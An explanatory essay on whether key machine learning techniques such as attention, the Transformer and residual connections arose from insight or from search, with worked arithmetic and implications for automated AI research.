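# Where Key Machine Learning Innovations Came From, and What Their Origins Imply for Automated Research

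## What a machine learning technique is, and what insight and search mean

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which a program acquires its behaviour from examples instead of from rules a programmer writes. Most current systems, including the language models behind chatbots, are neural networks. A neural network is a calculation done in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function and passes a new list to the next layer. Large models have billions of weights.

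Training sets the network's weights. The network produces an output for an example, and a formula called the loss measures, as a single number, how far that output is from the desired one. The training program then uses calculus to compute the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change as each weight changes. It shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with new examples.

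A network with one weight is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose it multiplies its input by a weight of 1, the input is 2 and the right answer is 6. The output is 2, so the squared-error loss is (2 − 6)² = 16. The gradient is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so raising the weight lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.05, the weight goes from 1 to 1 + 0.05 × 16 = 1.8, the output becomes 3.6 and the loss drops to 5.76.

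A machine learning technique is a reusable change to some part of this process. The best-known ones fall into four groups:

- An architecture is the arrangement of layers and connections. Attention, which weighs the parts of an input against one another, is an architectural technique. So are residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output.
- An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights. The fixed step of 0.05 is the simplest kind. Adam, a very widely used optimizer, adapts the step for each weight.
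- A method against overfitting helps a network that fits its training examples well but does badly on new ones. Dropout does this by switching off random parts of the network during training.
- A training objective is the quantity that training pushes up or down. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses a score based on people's judgements of which output is better.

All of this takes compute, or calculation, which researchers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. A common approximation is that training a language model takes six FLOP per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Training a model with one billion weights on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. One Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, would need roughly 33 hours for this at its peak speed, and longer in practice.

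Researchers can also measure how good a technique is by how much compute it saves. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, describes software progress as a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If an old method needs 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a level that a new one reaches with 10²⁰ FLOP, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of three.

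To estimate how far AI systems could speed up AI research, forecasters need to know what past discoveries required. A technique may have depended on a rare idea, good judgement about what to try, months of engineering or many experiments. AI can supply some of these more easily than others, and experiments need chips whether a person or an AI designs them.

### Two ends of a scale

A discovery is insight-driven if someone tried few candidates and had a specific reason, before the trials began, to expect the technique to work. It is search-driven if people tried many candidates, kept one because of its measured results, and explained it later, if at all. Most cases probably fall somewhere in between.

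Psychologists of creativity use a similar scale, from "blind" to "sighted". *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (Simonton, 2022) describes each candidate idea by three numbers between 0 and 1: p, the initial probability that the person produces the idea; u, how useful it turns out to be; and v, how much the person knew about its usefulness beforehand. A v of 0 means ignorance, about 0.5 an educated guess, and 1 full expertise. The closer v is to 0, the blinder the idea. When James Watson used molecular models to work out how the four bases of DNA line up, he knew that one of four combinations had to fit, so v was about 0.25 for each.

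Simonton then defines the creativity of an idea as c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v). An idea that is certain to work scores zero because it surprises nobody, so every creative idea is partly blind and needs a test. Simonton grants that this can look like a tautology, and it cannot show how much testing any particular technique took. But it does imply that the informed guess that starts an insight-driven discovery can still be wrong.

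An inventor who has a reason for trying something may still need many trials. Thomas Edison knew several specifications that a lamp filament had to meet, but the filaments he tested often failed one or another. Conversely, a first attempt can succeed for a different reason from the one its inventor had in mind. Simonton calls this a lucky guess and counts it as blind, even though it took only one trial.

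*Autoresearch*, a system that Andrej Karpathy introduced in 2026, is close to the search end. As *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) describes it, an AI agent repeatedly proposes a change to the code, trains briefly, and keeps the change only if the score improves. The agent doesn't need to explain why a change works in order to keep it. Prior knowledge still partly guides the search, because the language model that proposes the changes has learned from much of the published literature. According to the paper, this kind of loop tends to settle on small refinements of the current best version unless direction comes from outside.

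### Four steps from problem to technique

"Discovery" can mean a moment of inspiration or the whole process around it. The nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell separated the "happy thought" from developing and verifying it, but counted all three as discovery (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Scientific Discovery*). In *AI in Science*, the economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) similarly split research into generating a question, an idea, a design and a test, and multiply the productivity of the four stages together. In their model, a stage that works at a tenth of its former rate cuts total output to a tenth, however productive the other stages are.

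For machine learning, four slightly different steps are useful: noticing a problem, proposing a candidate, testing it, and showing that it works at scale. Suppose a team notices that the loss of its networks sometimes jumps during training. Someone proposes capping the size of the gradients. The team trains small networks with and without the cap and compares them, then uses the cap in a training run thousands of times larger. This process can combine insight and search. The team might work out why the loss jumps, then find the right cap by trying twenty values.

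Some evidence suggests that skill at one step does not carry over to the next. *rTaste* (2026) cites work by Si and colleagues in which model-generated research ideas had an advantage over human ones as proposals, but lost it once researchers carried the ideas out.

A technique must also work at large scale, and small tests don't reliably show whether it will. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A small test can also reject a good technique. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

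### Recombination, multiple discovery and research taste

Recombination means building a new technique mostly by joining parts that people already knew. In a broad sense, every discovery or invention may qualify. *Scientific Creativity* (Simonton, 2021) reports that the philosopher Paul Thagard analyzed 100 major discoveries and 100 inventions and found that every one combined earlier elements. A finer division is more useful because the broad sense doesn't distinguish among these cases.

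Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, sort solutions to machine learning problems into tuned (a known recipe with adjusted settings), composed (known parts in a new combination), modified (at least one part structurally changed) and invented (at least one part that does not exist in the literature). Of the solutions that 24 human experts produced for eight research tasks, 20% were tuned, 72% composed, 8% modified and none invented. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours of computation on one H100, which favours assembling known parts, so the same people might well invent more over years of open-ended work.

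Recombination can still be hard because the number of combinations grows so quickly. Agrawal and colleagues note that A ideas allow 2ᴬ − 1 combinations, so twenty known components give 1,048,575 and thirty give more than a billion. Nobody can test them all, so someone has to choose which to try.

Multiple discovery means that two or more people or teams reach the same idea independently. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* lists familiar examples, such as calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). Merton's *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) cites a 1922 list by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas of some 150 cases. People usually infer that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people attend to the problem.

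Merton went further, according to the historian John Hedley Brooke, and held that a discovery credited to one person is a multiple cut short, because the others stopped work once the winner published. This is plausible but difficult to check, since a researcher who drops a project after reading a rival's paper may leave no trace. A list of multiples also cannot show what share of all discoveries was made independently more than once, because it doesn't include the total number of discoveries. And several teams can arrive at the same technique either by the same reasoning or by similar searches, so independent discovery is stronger evidence that an idea was within reach than it is of how people reached it.

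Research taste is skill at choosing which ideas are worth testing and which experiments are worth running. *IdeaTaste* (2026) defines it more broadly, to include choosing what to read and which problems to pursue. *You can't skip exploration* treats taste as one of three things that determine research output, along with the number of experiments and the amount learned from each.

Jaffe and Sherburn measure the part of taste that concerns experiments. The person or AI model under test describes each experiment in words, and a separate AI system writes and runs the code, which keeps programming skill out of the comparison. By this measure, someone who reaches the expert's score with half the compute has twice the taste. The people who did best showed this skill by first measuring how much the score varied between identical runs and later ignoring any single-run improvement smaller than that.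 The measure leaves out the choice of problem, since the tasks come with a fixed goal and a reliable score.

### What a better hit rate is worth

The value of judgement is easy to work out in a simple case, where one candidate in 200 works and nothing distinguishes the good ones in advance. If h is the hit rate, the chance that the first success comes at test number n is (1 − h)ⁿ⁻¹ × h. The average number of tests needed is 1/h, here 200, though luck can make the actual number much higher or lower. After 200 tests there is still a 37% chance of having found nothing, and a team that wants a 95% chance of success must plan for almost 600 tests.

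Suppose the team has enough judgement to discard half of the candidates untested without losing a good one. The hit rate rises to one in 100, and the average falls to 100 tests. Doubling the compute instead would get through the original 200 tests in the same time. In general, a search takes c / (h × R) days on average, where c is the compute for one test, h is the hit rate and R is the compute available per day. Doubling either h or R halves the average time, but doubling h through better judgement also halves the total compute used, while doubling R leaves that total unchanged.

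Judgement can guide a search to varying degrees. *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) models an innovator who ranks candidates by their predicted chance of success, using theory, intuition or AI, then tests down the list until one works or the next is not worth testing. A better ranking puts the successes nearer the top. If half the candidates tested succeed, finding a success takes two tests on average, which is how an insight-driven discovery would appear in this model.

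Judgement and compute are interchangeable only up to a point. Extra chips often run tests in parallel, and Jaffe and Sherburn point out that this is a poor substitute for time, because researchers with more time can use the result of one experiment to plan the next. The difference is negligible for 200 unrelated tests, but it grows when each result should affect the choice of the next experiment.

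### Placing a case on the scale

Five questions help to decide how far a technique came from insight and how far from search.

- Did a reason come before the result? A dated note, talk or earlier paper that predicts success is better evidence than an explanation in the final publication.
- How many candidates did people try? The count should include other teams' attempts at the same problem, where anyone recorded them.
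- Did the first trial work? A blind guess at one in 200 succeeds at once 0.5% of the time, and a guess at one in two does so 50% of the time. Taken alone, an immediate success therefore favours insight by 100 to 1.
- Did others find it independently? If so, the idea probably depended less on one exceptional person.
- Did the original explanation survive? If later experiments contradict it, the inventors may have made a lucky guess, however convincing their reasoning seemed.

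The answers may conflict. A technique might follow from a clear argument and work on the first trial, but for a reason its inventors had not considered.

### Why origin stories are weak evidence

Most accounts of how a technique originated come from the people who succeeded, after they knew it worked. This makes answers to the third question especially unreliable. If 200 teams each try one blind guess with a 1 in 200 chance of working, there is a 63% chance that at least one team succeeds. That team can truthfully report that its idea worked on the first try, even though the field as a whole carried out a search. The odds of 100 to 1 apply only if the case wasn't chosen because it succeeded.

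Historians have further reasons for caution. Simon Schaffer examined four cases that natural philosophers of the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries treated as discoveries, and could not locate any of them as a single event with an unambiguous author. Wilson, in *Science's Imagined Pasts*, argues that writing history is part of what scientists do, which makes them interested parties as well as witnesses. Telling the same story twice does not make a scientist's account much more reliable. In *Narrative stability in interview accounts*, social scientists compared interviews about a discovery that members of one research group had given fifteen years apart, and expressly declined to treat the repetition as confirmation of what had happened.

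Failed ideas leave few records. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024) examines research that uses machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow and similar problems. Of 232 abstracts that mentioned experimental results, 220 (94.8%) gave only positive ones, 12 gave both kinds, and none gave only negative ones. This is one subfield, and abstracts tend to stress good news, but the paper also presents statistical evidence that negative results go unreported. *Position* (2024) reports that publications in machine learning generally consist almost exclusively of positive results. Automated research may have the same gap, because *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that AI systems that learn from the published record inherit its bias.

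Unreported failures make success rates look too high, because the successes are visible but the number of attempts is not. They also make explanations harder to check. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) observes that without the negative results it is harder to establish what caused the positive ones. The "HARK" in its title stands for "hypothesising after the results are known", which means presenting an explanation as if it had come before the results. A paper that moves smoothly from theory to experiment may describe the work in the order it happened, or it may reorder a search to read better.

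These problems affect some records less than others. Dated drafts and code can show whether a reason came before a result, and a paper that lists its failed variants gives a minimum number of trials. Accounts from people who tried the same thing and gave up would be even more valuable, but they are the hardest to find.

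## Attention and the Transformer

Attention and the Transformer are separate inventions. A university group in Montreal added attention to a translation system in 2014. In 2017, eight researchers at Google made attention the core of a new architecture, the Transformer. Almost every large language model since then has used some version of the Transformer. ICLR (2025), a major machine learning conference, chose the Montreal paper as runner-up for its Test of Time award, which honours work from ten years earlier.

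### A whole sentence in one vector

In early 2014, translating with a single neural network was new. These systems usually had two parts. An encoder processed the source sentence one word at a time and updated a vector (a list of numbers) after each word. A decoder then produced the translation one word at a time from the encoder's final vector. Both parts were recurrent neural networks, in which the calculation for each word depends on the result for the previous word.

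The final vector had the same length whether the sentence contained five words or fifty. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this limited the whole system's performance, because Cho and colleagues had already shown that translation quality fell quickly as sentences got longer. In an account for Turing Post's *What Is the Attention Mechanism?*, Bengio compares the old method to reading a whole book in French and then writing the English version from memory.

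### Attention as a weighted average

The Montreal system keeps a separate vector for every source word. Each time the decoder produces a word, it combines these vectors in new proportions. If hⱼ is the vector for source word j, and sᵢ₋₁ is the state of the decoder just before it produces output word i, the calculation has three steps:

1. A small neural network, a, scores how relevant each source word is: eᵢⱼ = a(sᵢ₋₁, hⱼ).
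2. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1: αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ).
3. The weighted average of the word vectors goes to the decoder: cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼhⱼ.

"The black cat" becomes "le chat noir" in French, where the noun comes before the adjective. To keep the arithmetic short, this example gives each source word a vector of two numbers (the real system used 2,000): (1, 0) for "the", (0, 2) for "black" and (3, 1) for "cat". If the scores before the second French word are 0, 1 and 3, their exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 20.09. These add up to about 23.8, so the weights are 0.042, 0.114 and 0.844. The weighted average is 0.042 × (1, 0) + 0.114 × (0, 2) + 0.844 × (3, 1), or about (2.57, 1.07). Most of it comes from "cat", which the decoder needs to produce "chat". If the scores for the third word are 0, 3 and 1, the average becomes (0.38, 1.80), which comes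 mostly from "black", so the change in word order causes no difficulty.

The weights are "soft", meaning they spread over several words instead of picking one. A small change in a score therefore makes a small change in the output, so the gradient can pass through the calculation and training can adjust the scoring network along with the rest of the model. Soft weights also help with grammar. To translate "the man" as "l'homme", the decoder needs information about both words, because the form of the French article depends on the noun.

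Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio tested the method on English-to-French translation, using BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a machine translation matches human ones. A plain encoder-decoder trained on sentences of up to 50 words scored 17.82, and the version with attention scored 26.75. Both trained for about 110 hours on the same type of chip, and the attention model made fewer than half as many weight updates, so longer training doesn't explain the gain. The plain model's score dropped sharply on long sentences, while the attention model's did not drop even at 50 words or more. After more training, the attention model reached 28.45, still behind the 33.30 of Moses, a conventional translation system. It scored slightly higher than Moses, 36.15 to 35.63, on sentences that contained only words from its 30,000-word vocabulary.

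### How the Montreal group found it

Cho says in Super Data Science Podcast's *Attention, World Models and the Future of AI, with Prof. Kyunghyun Cho* (2026) that Bengio offered him four topics when he arrived in Montreal in August 2013. He picked machine translation, although he had no training in it. Recurrent networks proved hard to train. Then a Google team under Ilya Sutskever built a very similar system and made it work much better, using eight GPUs (chips that do many calculations at once) where Montreal used one. Cho saw three ways to improve: more data, more compute or a better algorithm. He considered only a better algorithm suitable for a university.

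Bengio was so convinced of the topic that he sent visiting student interns to Cho to work on it. Cho recalls that they were "just trying out all those random things". One of them was Dzmitry Bahdanau, whose own account Turing Post reproduces. He went through three designs:

- Two cursors, one moving through the source sentence and one through the translation, an idea he took from an earlier model by Alex Graves. Bahdanau decided that it was impractical for translation and too complex to build during his internship.
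- Cursors that moved in step, so that each output word drew on the source word in the same position. This amounts to attention with fixed weights along a diagonal. It worked, but he found it inelegant, and it has no way of adapting to a change such as "black cat" to "chat noir".
- A cursor whose position the decoder learned to search for. Bahdanau says that translation exercises at school partly inspired this, because his eyes had moved back and forth between the two texts. He expressed the search as a softmax followed by a weighted average, and it "worked great from the very first try".

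Cho's account agrees on the main points. Bahdanau sketched the method on paper one morning, and about halfway through, Cho was sure it would work. Three or four days later they had a working version. Cho says this was one of very few ideas, perhaps the only one, that he could judge so quickly. If he remembers correctly, he was confident before they had any results, which is necessary for a discovery to count as insight-driven.

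These are recollections from after the work had succeeded, and some details don't match. Bahdanau remembers Bengio adding the word "attention" to the paper's conclusion, but Turing Post found it on the fourth page, in the description of the decoder. Bengio describes his own insight about how people translate, and says the group knew of earlier work on attending to parts of an image. Bahdanau traces the idea to the lab and denies any influence from cognitive science papers. Both could be right about their own thinking, but it's hard to tell how much each contributed. The reason for the design is much more certain, because the 2014 paper cites the earlier evidence about long sentences.

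The design that worked on the first try was Bahdanau's third, and the second had already shown that a moving focus could work. Other interns had been testing ideas for the same problem, and nobody seems to have recorded how many. By the tests for telling insight from search, this case is still much closer to insight, because Bahdanau went through few designs, each had a reason behind it, and the final one addressed a weakness the group had already identified.

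Its explanation has largely held up too, though it was incomplete. The scores on long sentences fit the idea of a bottleneck, but attention improved translation of sentences of every length. Cho now puts more weight on the vanishing gradient, a problem in which the training signal fades as it passes back through the many steps of a recurrent network. Attention gives that signal a short route from each output word to each source word. Bahdanau says he did not foresee attention becoming the main operation of a network.

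### Whether such jumps can be planned

Cho argues from his experience that better algorithms need an "aha moment", which nobody can produce systematically. By contrast, a company can plan to collect more data or buy more compute, and can put a price on both.

The Montreal story supports part of this. Bengio could not have predicted, on any budget, when the idea would arrive or which intern would have it. But he made it more likely by choosing a problem that exposed the weakness of recurrent networks and by keeping several people on it. A lab can do the same deliberately, even if it can't predict when any one success will come. Later in the same interview, Cho hopes that aha moments can "perhaps" become systematic, but he is talking about algorithms that actively look for rare and informative data, which is not quite the same as planning a research idea.

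Other researchers were also close to inventing attention. In 2013 Graves published a network that produced handwriting from text, using weights to decide which characters to draw on at each step. Bahdanau and colleagues describe this approach as similar to theirs but severely limited for translation, because its focus could only move forward. That suits handwriting, but not translation between languages with different word orders.

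Two more versions appeared in October 2014, a month after the Montreal paper. Graves and colleagues at Google DeepMind published Neural Turing Machines, and Jason Weston's group at Facebook published Memory Networks. Both used a score to decide which stored vectors were relevant to the task at hand. Bahdanau says that neither influenced him, and the dates make it unlikely that any of the three groups copied another. (Jürgen Schmidhuber claims priority for related work from the early 1990s.)

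Bahdanau thinks attention was inevitable. In his view, it is a natural way to make the connections in a network flexible, and only the lack of fast enough GPUs had delayed it. Three groups published related mechanisms within weeks of one another, which supports his view. If he is right, his insight probably brought attention to translation months rather than years earlier than it would otherwise have arrived. The discovery would then have depended less on one person, but it still would not have been a product of search.

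### Why Google's researchers dropped recurrence

Attention was at first an addition to recurrent networks. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) notes that this was still so in all but a few cases. Recurrence made training slow because a network can't process the fiftieth word until it has processed the forty-ninth, which leaves much of the capacity of a chip built for parallel work unused.

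Jakob Uszkoreit had found evidence against recurrence about two years earlier. He told the venture capital firm a16z that his team at Google was working on search problems with trillions of words of training data. Some of the networks they tried treated a text as an unordered bag of words, so they could not tell a request for only Italian restaurants from a request for all restaurants except Italian ones. They still outperformed recurrent networks because they trained 10 to 20 times faster, and sometimes 100 times faster, which let them learn from far more data.

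This suggested a design that kept the speed but let words affect one another. In 2016 Uszkoreit and three coauthors published a paper on decomposable attention, a method for comparing two sentences without a recurrent network. The paper shows that the reason for the Transformer predated it.

Self-attention applies the same weighted average within a single sentence. *Transformer* (Uszkoreit, 2017) gives the example "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". The model computes a new vector for "bank" by comparing that word with every other word, and "river" can receive a high weight however far away it is. A recurrent network has to carry the information through every word in between.

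The number of operations is easy to estimate in advance. For n words with vectors of d numbers, a self-attention layer takes on the order of n² × d operations, and a recurrent layer takes on the order of n × d². With 50 words and 512 numbers per vector, that is about 1.3 million operations for self-attention and 13 million for the recurrent layer. The recurrent layer also needs 50 steps in sequence, while self-attention needs a fixed number regardless of length. Self-attention no longer takes fewer operations once the text has more words than each vector has numbers, but few sentences are that long.

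Other members of the team remember different motives. Noam Shazeer told The Batch's *AI Transformed* that recurrent networks wasted time moving data in and out of memory. He joined after hearing colleagues in a hallway propose replacing them with attention. According to *USC Alumni Paved Path for ChatGPT* (Dawson, 2023), Ashish Vaswani wanted one model for text, images and every other kind of data. All three motives were reasons to replace recurrence with attention. Rival teams were also trying to overcome the slowness of recurrence. Their systems, such as ByteNet and ConvS2S, used convolutions, which combine each word with its neighbours, but linking two words still took more operations the further apart they were.

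### Who did what

A note in the paper says that all eight authors contributed equally and that their order is random. It divides the work as follows:

- Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrence with self-attention and started the effort to test it.
- Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin designed and built the first Transformer models.
- Shazeer proposed scaled dot-product attention, multi-head attention and the method of representing word positions.
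- Niki Parmar designed, tuned and evaluated "countless model variants".
- Llion Jones tried further variants and wrote the first codebase, along with tools for running the model efficiently and visualising it.
- Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez built its replacement, a software library called Tensor2Tensor. The note credits this with "greatly improving results and massively accelerating our research".

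Uszkoreit told a16z that the Transformer came from many necessary contributions, including good software, rather than from one big spark. He doubts that anyone is a leading expert in every area involved. The paper's contribution note supports his account, since at least four of the eight researchers spent much of their time on variants or code.

### Dot products, scaling and heads

The Transformer keeps the encoder and decoder but removes recurrence and convolution from both. It also changes how attention calculates its scores. Each word gives rise to three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To score one word against another, the model takes the dot product of the first word's query and the second word's key, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the output is the weighted average of the values. For a whole sentence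 at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked into tables Q, K and V, the formula is:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Here dₖ is the number of entries in each key. Dot products are much faster than the small scoring network from Montreal, because chips and software multiply matrices very efficiently. But Britz and colleagues had earlier compared translation architectures and found that dot products performed worse when the vectors were long.

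Vaswani and colleagues suspected that the scores were becoming too large. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, their dot product has a variance of dₖ, the number of entries in each. With 64 entries, a typical score is therefore around 8 in size. For two words with scores of 8 and 0, softmax gives weights of 0.9997 and 0.0003, and the gradient almost vanishes. Dividing by √64 = 8 turns the scores into 1 and 0, and the weights into 0.73 and 0.27, which training can still change. A line of algebra suggested this remedy for a problem that someone else's search had exposed.

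Multi-head attention runs several of these calculations in parallel, each with its own learned queries, keys and values. Separate heads can distinguish relationships between words that a single average tends to blur together. The standard model has eight heads of 64 numbers each instead of one head of 512, so the total computation stays about the same.

Self-attention by itself does not represent word order, so the team added a vector for each position, calculated from sine and cosine waves. They expected the waves to make relative distances between words easy for the model to learn.

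Most of the remaining parts already existed, including residual connections, layer normalisation (which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range), dropout and Adam, all from the previous few years. This is recombination on a large scale, although self-attention also replaced recurrence.

### What the ablations show

An ablation removes or changes one component to measure what it contributed. The team trained a base model for 12 hours on eight GPUs and listed 18 variations of it, as well as one larger model. If each variation took as long as the base model, the 18 variations took about nine days in total on one eight-GPU machine. The scores below are for English-to-German translation on a development set, which researchers use to choose settings.

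| Change to the base model | BLEU | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 25.8 | – |
| One head instead of eight | 24.9 | −0.9 |
| 16 heads | 25.8 | 0.0 |
| 32 heads | 25.4 | −0.4 |
| Keys of 16 numbers instead of 64 | 25.1 | −0.7 |
| Two layers instead of six | 23.7 | −2.1 |
| Eight layers | 25.5 | −0.3 |
| No dropout | 24.6 | −1.2 |
| Learned position vectors instead of waves | 25.7 | −0.1 |

Multiple heads helped, as Shazeer's reasoning implied, but that reasoning didn't determine how many to use. Eight and 16 worked equally well, while 32 did worse. There was also a reason for using wave-shaped position vectors, but vectors the model learned did almost exactly as well. The team kept the waves because they might work better on sentences longer than any in training. Removing dropout, which others had invented, hurt performance more than using a single head.

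The smaller differences may be noise. The paper gives one score for each variation and doesn't report how much scores vary between identical runs. The eight-layer model scored lower than the six-layer model on BLEU but slightly better on perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts each word, so a BLEU gap of 0.3 may mean little.

The table tests the settings of the Transformer and not its central idea, since no row restores recurrence or removes the scaling by √dₖ. It also gives only a minimum number of trials, because Parmar's "countless" variants must have included many that the paper left out. Even the number of layers was chosen empirically, according to Uszkoreit's article.

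### Separating the reason from the tuning

On the standard English-to-German test, the base Transformer scored 27.3 BLEU, about 1.3 points above the best earlier single model (26.03) and 0.9 above the best earlier combination of models (26.36). Removing dropout or using only one attention head lowered its score on the development set by similar amounts. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different sentences, but it suggests that a less carefully tuned Transformer might only have matched its rivals on quality.

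The Transformer's speed depended much less on tuning than its quality did. A model with one attention head needs about as much computation as one with eight, and it still processes every word in parallel. Uszkoreit and Shazeer also had a reason to expect the gain in speed, whereas the gain in quality surprised at least one of the authors. At an event NVIDIA held in 2024, Jones recalled that the team had begun removing parts of the model to see how much worse it would get, and that it started getting better, which led to the paper's title. These removals were trials whose results contradicted the team's expectations, so they count as search, although the plan to replace recurrence does not.

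The parts of the Transformer thus had different origins. Replacing recurrence with self-attention had a clear reason and an earlier success behind it, and it brought the expected speed. The number of heads and layers, the learning rate and the amount of dropout came from repeated experiments. The large improvement that followed the second codebase suggests that the first versions performed much worse than the published one.

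The Transformer's success at translation probably did not come only from tuning, because the model also did well on a different task with little further tuning. The team trained a four-layer Transformer to work out the grammatical structure of English sentences. They ran a small number of experiments to choose a few settings and kept the rest from the translation model. When trained on the same 40,000 sentences as the earlier systems in their comparison, it outperformed all but one of them.

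## Residual connections and the dispute over credit

Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, are among the parts that the Transformer took from earlier work. In December 2015, Kaiming He, Xiangyu Zhang, Shaoqing Ren and Jian Sun of Microsoft Research Asia published ResNet, an image-recognition network that used these connections to reach 152 layers. According to Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Who invented deep residual learning?* (2025), their paper was by then the most cited scientific article of the century. Schmidhuber, of the Swiss AI lab IDSIA, disputes that the four invented the idea and traces it to a 1991 thesis by his student Sepp Hochreiter.

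### Deeper networks that trained worse

The best image-recognition networks of the time had between 16 and 30 layers, and more layers had generally meant better results. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) tested whether adding layers would keep helping, starting with "plain" networks, which have no shortcuts. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, a plain network with 56 layers made more errors than one with 20. The same happened on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. A plain network with 34 layers misclassified 28.54% of the validation images, while one with 18 layers misclassified 27.94%.

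Overfitting can't explain this, because the deeper networks did worse on their training examples too. Kaiming He and colleagues call the problem degradation, and they cite two earlier reports of it, one by He and Sun.

Degradation is puzzling because a deeper network should always be able to match a shallower one. Extending a trained 18-layer network with 16 layers that copy their input gives a 34-layer network with exactly the same error. The deeper network therefore has a solution at least that good, but training fails to find it. Kaiming He and colleagues suspected that ordinary layers have trouble learning to copy their input.

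A residual block makes copying easy. It computes

y = F(x) + x

where x is the input and F is the calculation done by two or three ordinary layers. If all the weights in F are zero, then F(x) = 0 and the block copies its input. If the input is 5 and the best output is 5.2, F only has to learn the difference, 0.2. The team conceded that an exact copy is rarely the best output, but expected small corrections to be easier to learn than a whole new function. Their measurements fit this: layers in ResNets generally produced smaller outputs than layers in plain networks, and the outputs shrank further as the networks got deeper.

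The argument covers only training error, so extra layers can still increase the error on new images. A ResNet with 1,202 layers had a training error below 0.1% on CIFAR-10, but its test error was 7.93%, compared with 6.43% for one with 110 layers. The team attributed the gap to overfitting.

### Vanishing gradients

Many explanations of residual connections start from a different problem, vanishing gradients. To adjust an early layer, training has to pass the gradient back through every later layer, and each one multiplies it by some factor. If that factor is 0.9, about 0.5% of the gradient remains after 50 layers (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005).

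With a shortcut, the factor for each block is the slope of F(x) + x, which is the slope of F plus 1. If the slope of F is 0.01, the factor is 1.01, and the gradient after 50 blocks is about 1.64 times its original size. Without the shortcut, a slope of 0.01 would leave 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of it. He (2016), in *Deep Residual Networks*, a conference tutorial, gives the general rule:

gradient at an early block = gradient at a late block × (1 + c)

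Here c is the combined effect of all the layers in between. The 1 is the direct term, which reaches the early block undiminished, no matter how many blocks there are. The gradient vanishes only if c is close to −1, which He considers unlikely.

Kaiming He and colleagues argued in their 2015 paper that vanishing gradients were probably not the cause of degradation. Their plain networks used batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers in each layer and so keeps the forward signal from dying out. They also checked the backward gradients and found them healthy in size. The plain 34-layer network still reached competitive accuracy, so training was working to some extent, and training it for three times as long did not remove the problem. They conjectured that deep plain networks improve at an exponentially slow rate, and left the reason to future work.

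The two accounts are compatible, since a gradient can have a reasonable size and still lead to slow progress. The rule from the tutorial also led to a better design. The rule holds exactly only if nothing is applied after the addition, but the original ResNet applied a function there that turns negative numbers into zero. Kaiming He's team moved that function inside F. On CIFAR-100, this cut the error of a 1,001-layer network from 27.82% to 22.71%.

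### Plain networks against ResNets

Simple shortcuts add no weights and almost no computation, so the team could compare networks that were otherwise identical. With 34 layers, the ResNet's error on ImageNet was 25.03%, against 28.54% for the plain network. With 18 layers, the errors were about equal (27.88% for the ResNet and 27.94% for the plain network), although the ResNet learned faster. The shortcuts therefore improved accuracy only once the network was deep enough for degradation to set in. Slightly different ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers reduced the error to 22.85%, 21.75% and 21.43%.

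For the contest, the team combined six ResNets. The ensemble's five best guesses missed the correct category for 3.57% of the test images, compared with 6.66% for the previous year's winner. Residual connections did not account for all of this gain, since another team had already reached 4.82% without them, using batch normalisation.

The experiments took a moderate amount of compute. The team trained for up to 600,000 steps of 256 images, and the largest network needs 11.3 billion multiply-adds per image. If the backward pass takes twice as much compute as the forward pass, training that network took up to about 10¹⁹ FLOP, or less than three hours on one H100 at peak speed. The CIFAR-10 networks trained on two GPUs.

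The team also tested what the shortcut should carry. A plain copy is impossible where F changes the number of values, so they tried padding the input with zeros there (25.03% error), using learned weights only there (24.52%) and using learned weights on every shortcut (24.19%). All three beat the plain network by a wide margin, so they kept plain copies wherever possible because these cost less. In 2016 they tried more variants with 110 layers on CIFAR-10:

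| What the shortcut carries | Test error |
|---|---:|
| The input, unchanged | 6.6% |
| The input times a learned gate, with F(x) times one minus the gate | 8.7% |
| The input passed through a convolution | 12.2% |
| Half the input, added to half of F(x) | 12.4% |
| The input times a learned gate, with F(x) unchanged | 12.9% |
| The input with random parts switched off | over 20% |

Multiplication on the shortcuts is a problem because its effect compounds. Halving the signal on each of this network's 54 shortcuts scales the direct term by 0.5⁵⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷, so the term almost disappears.

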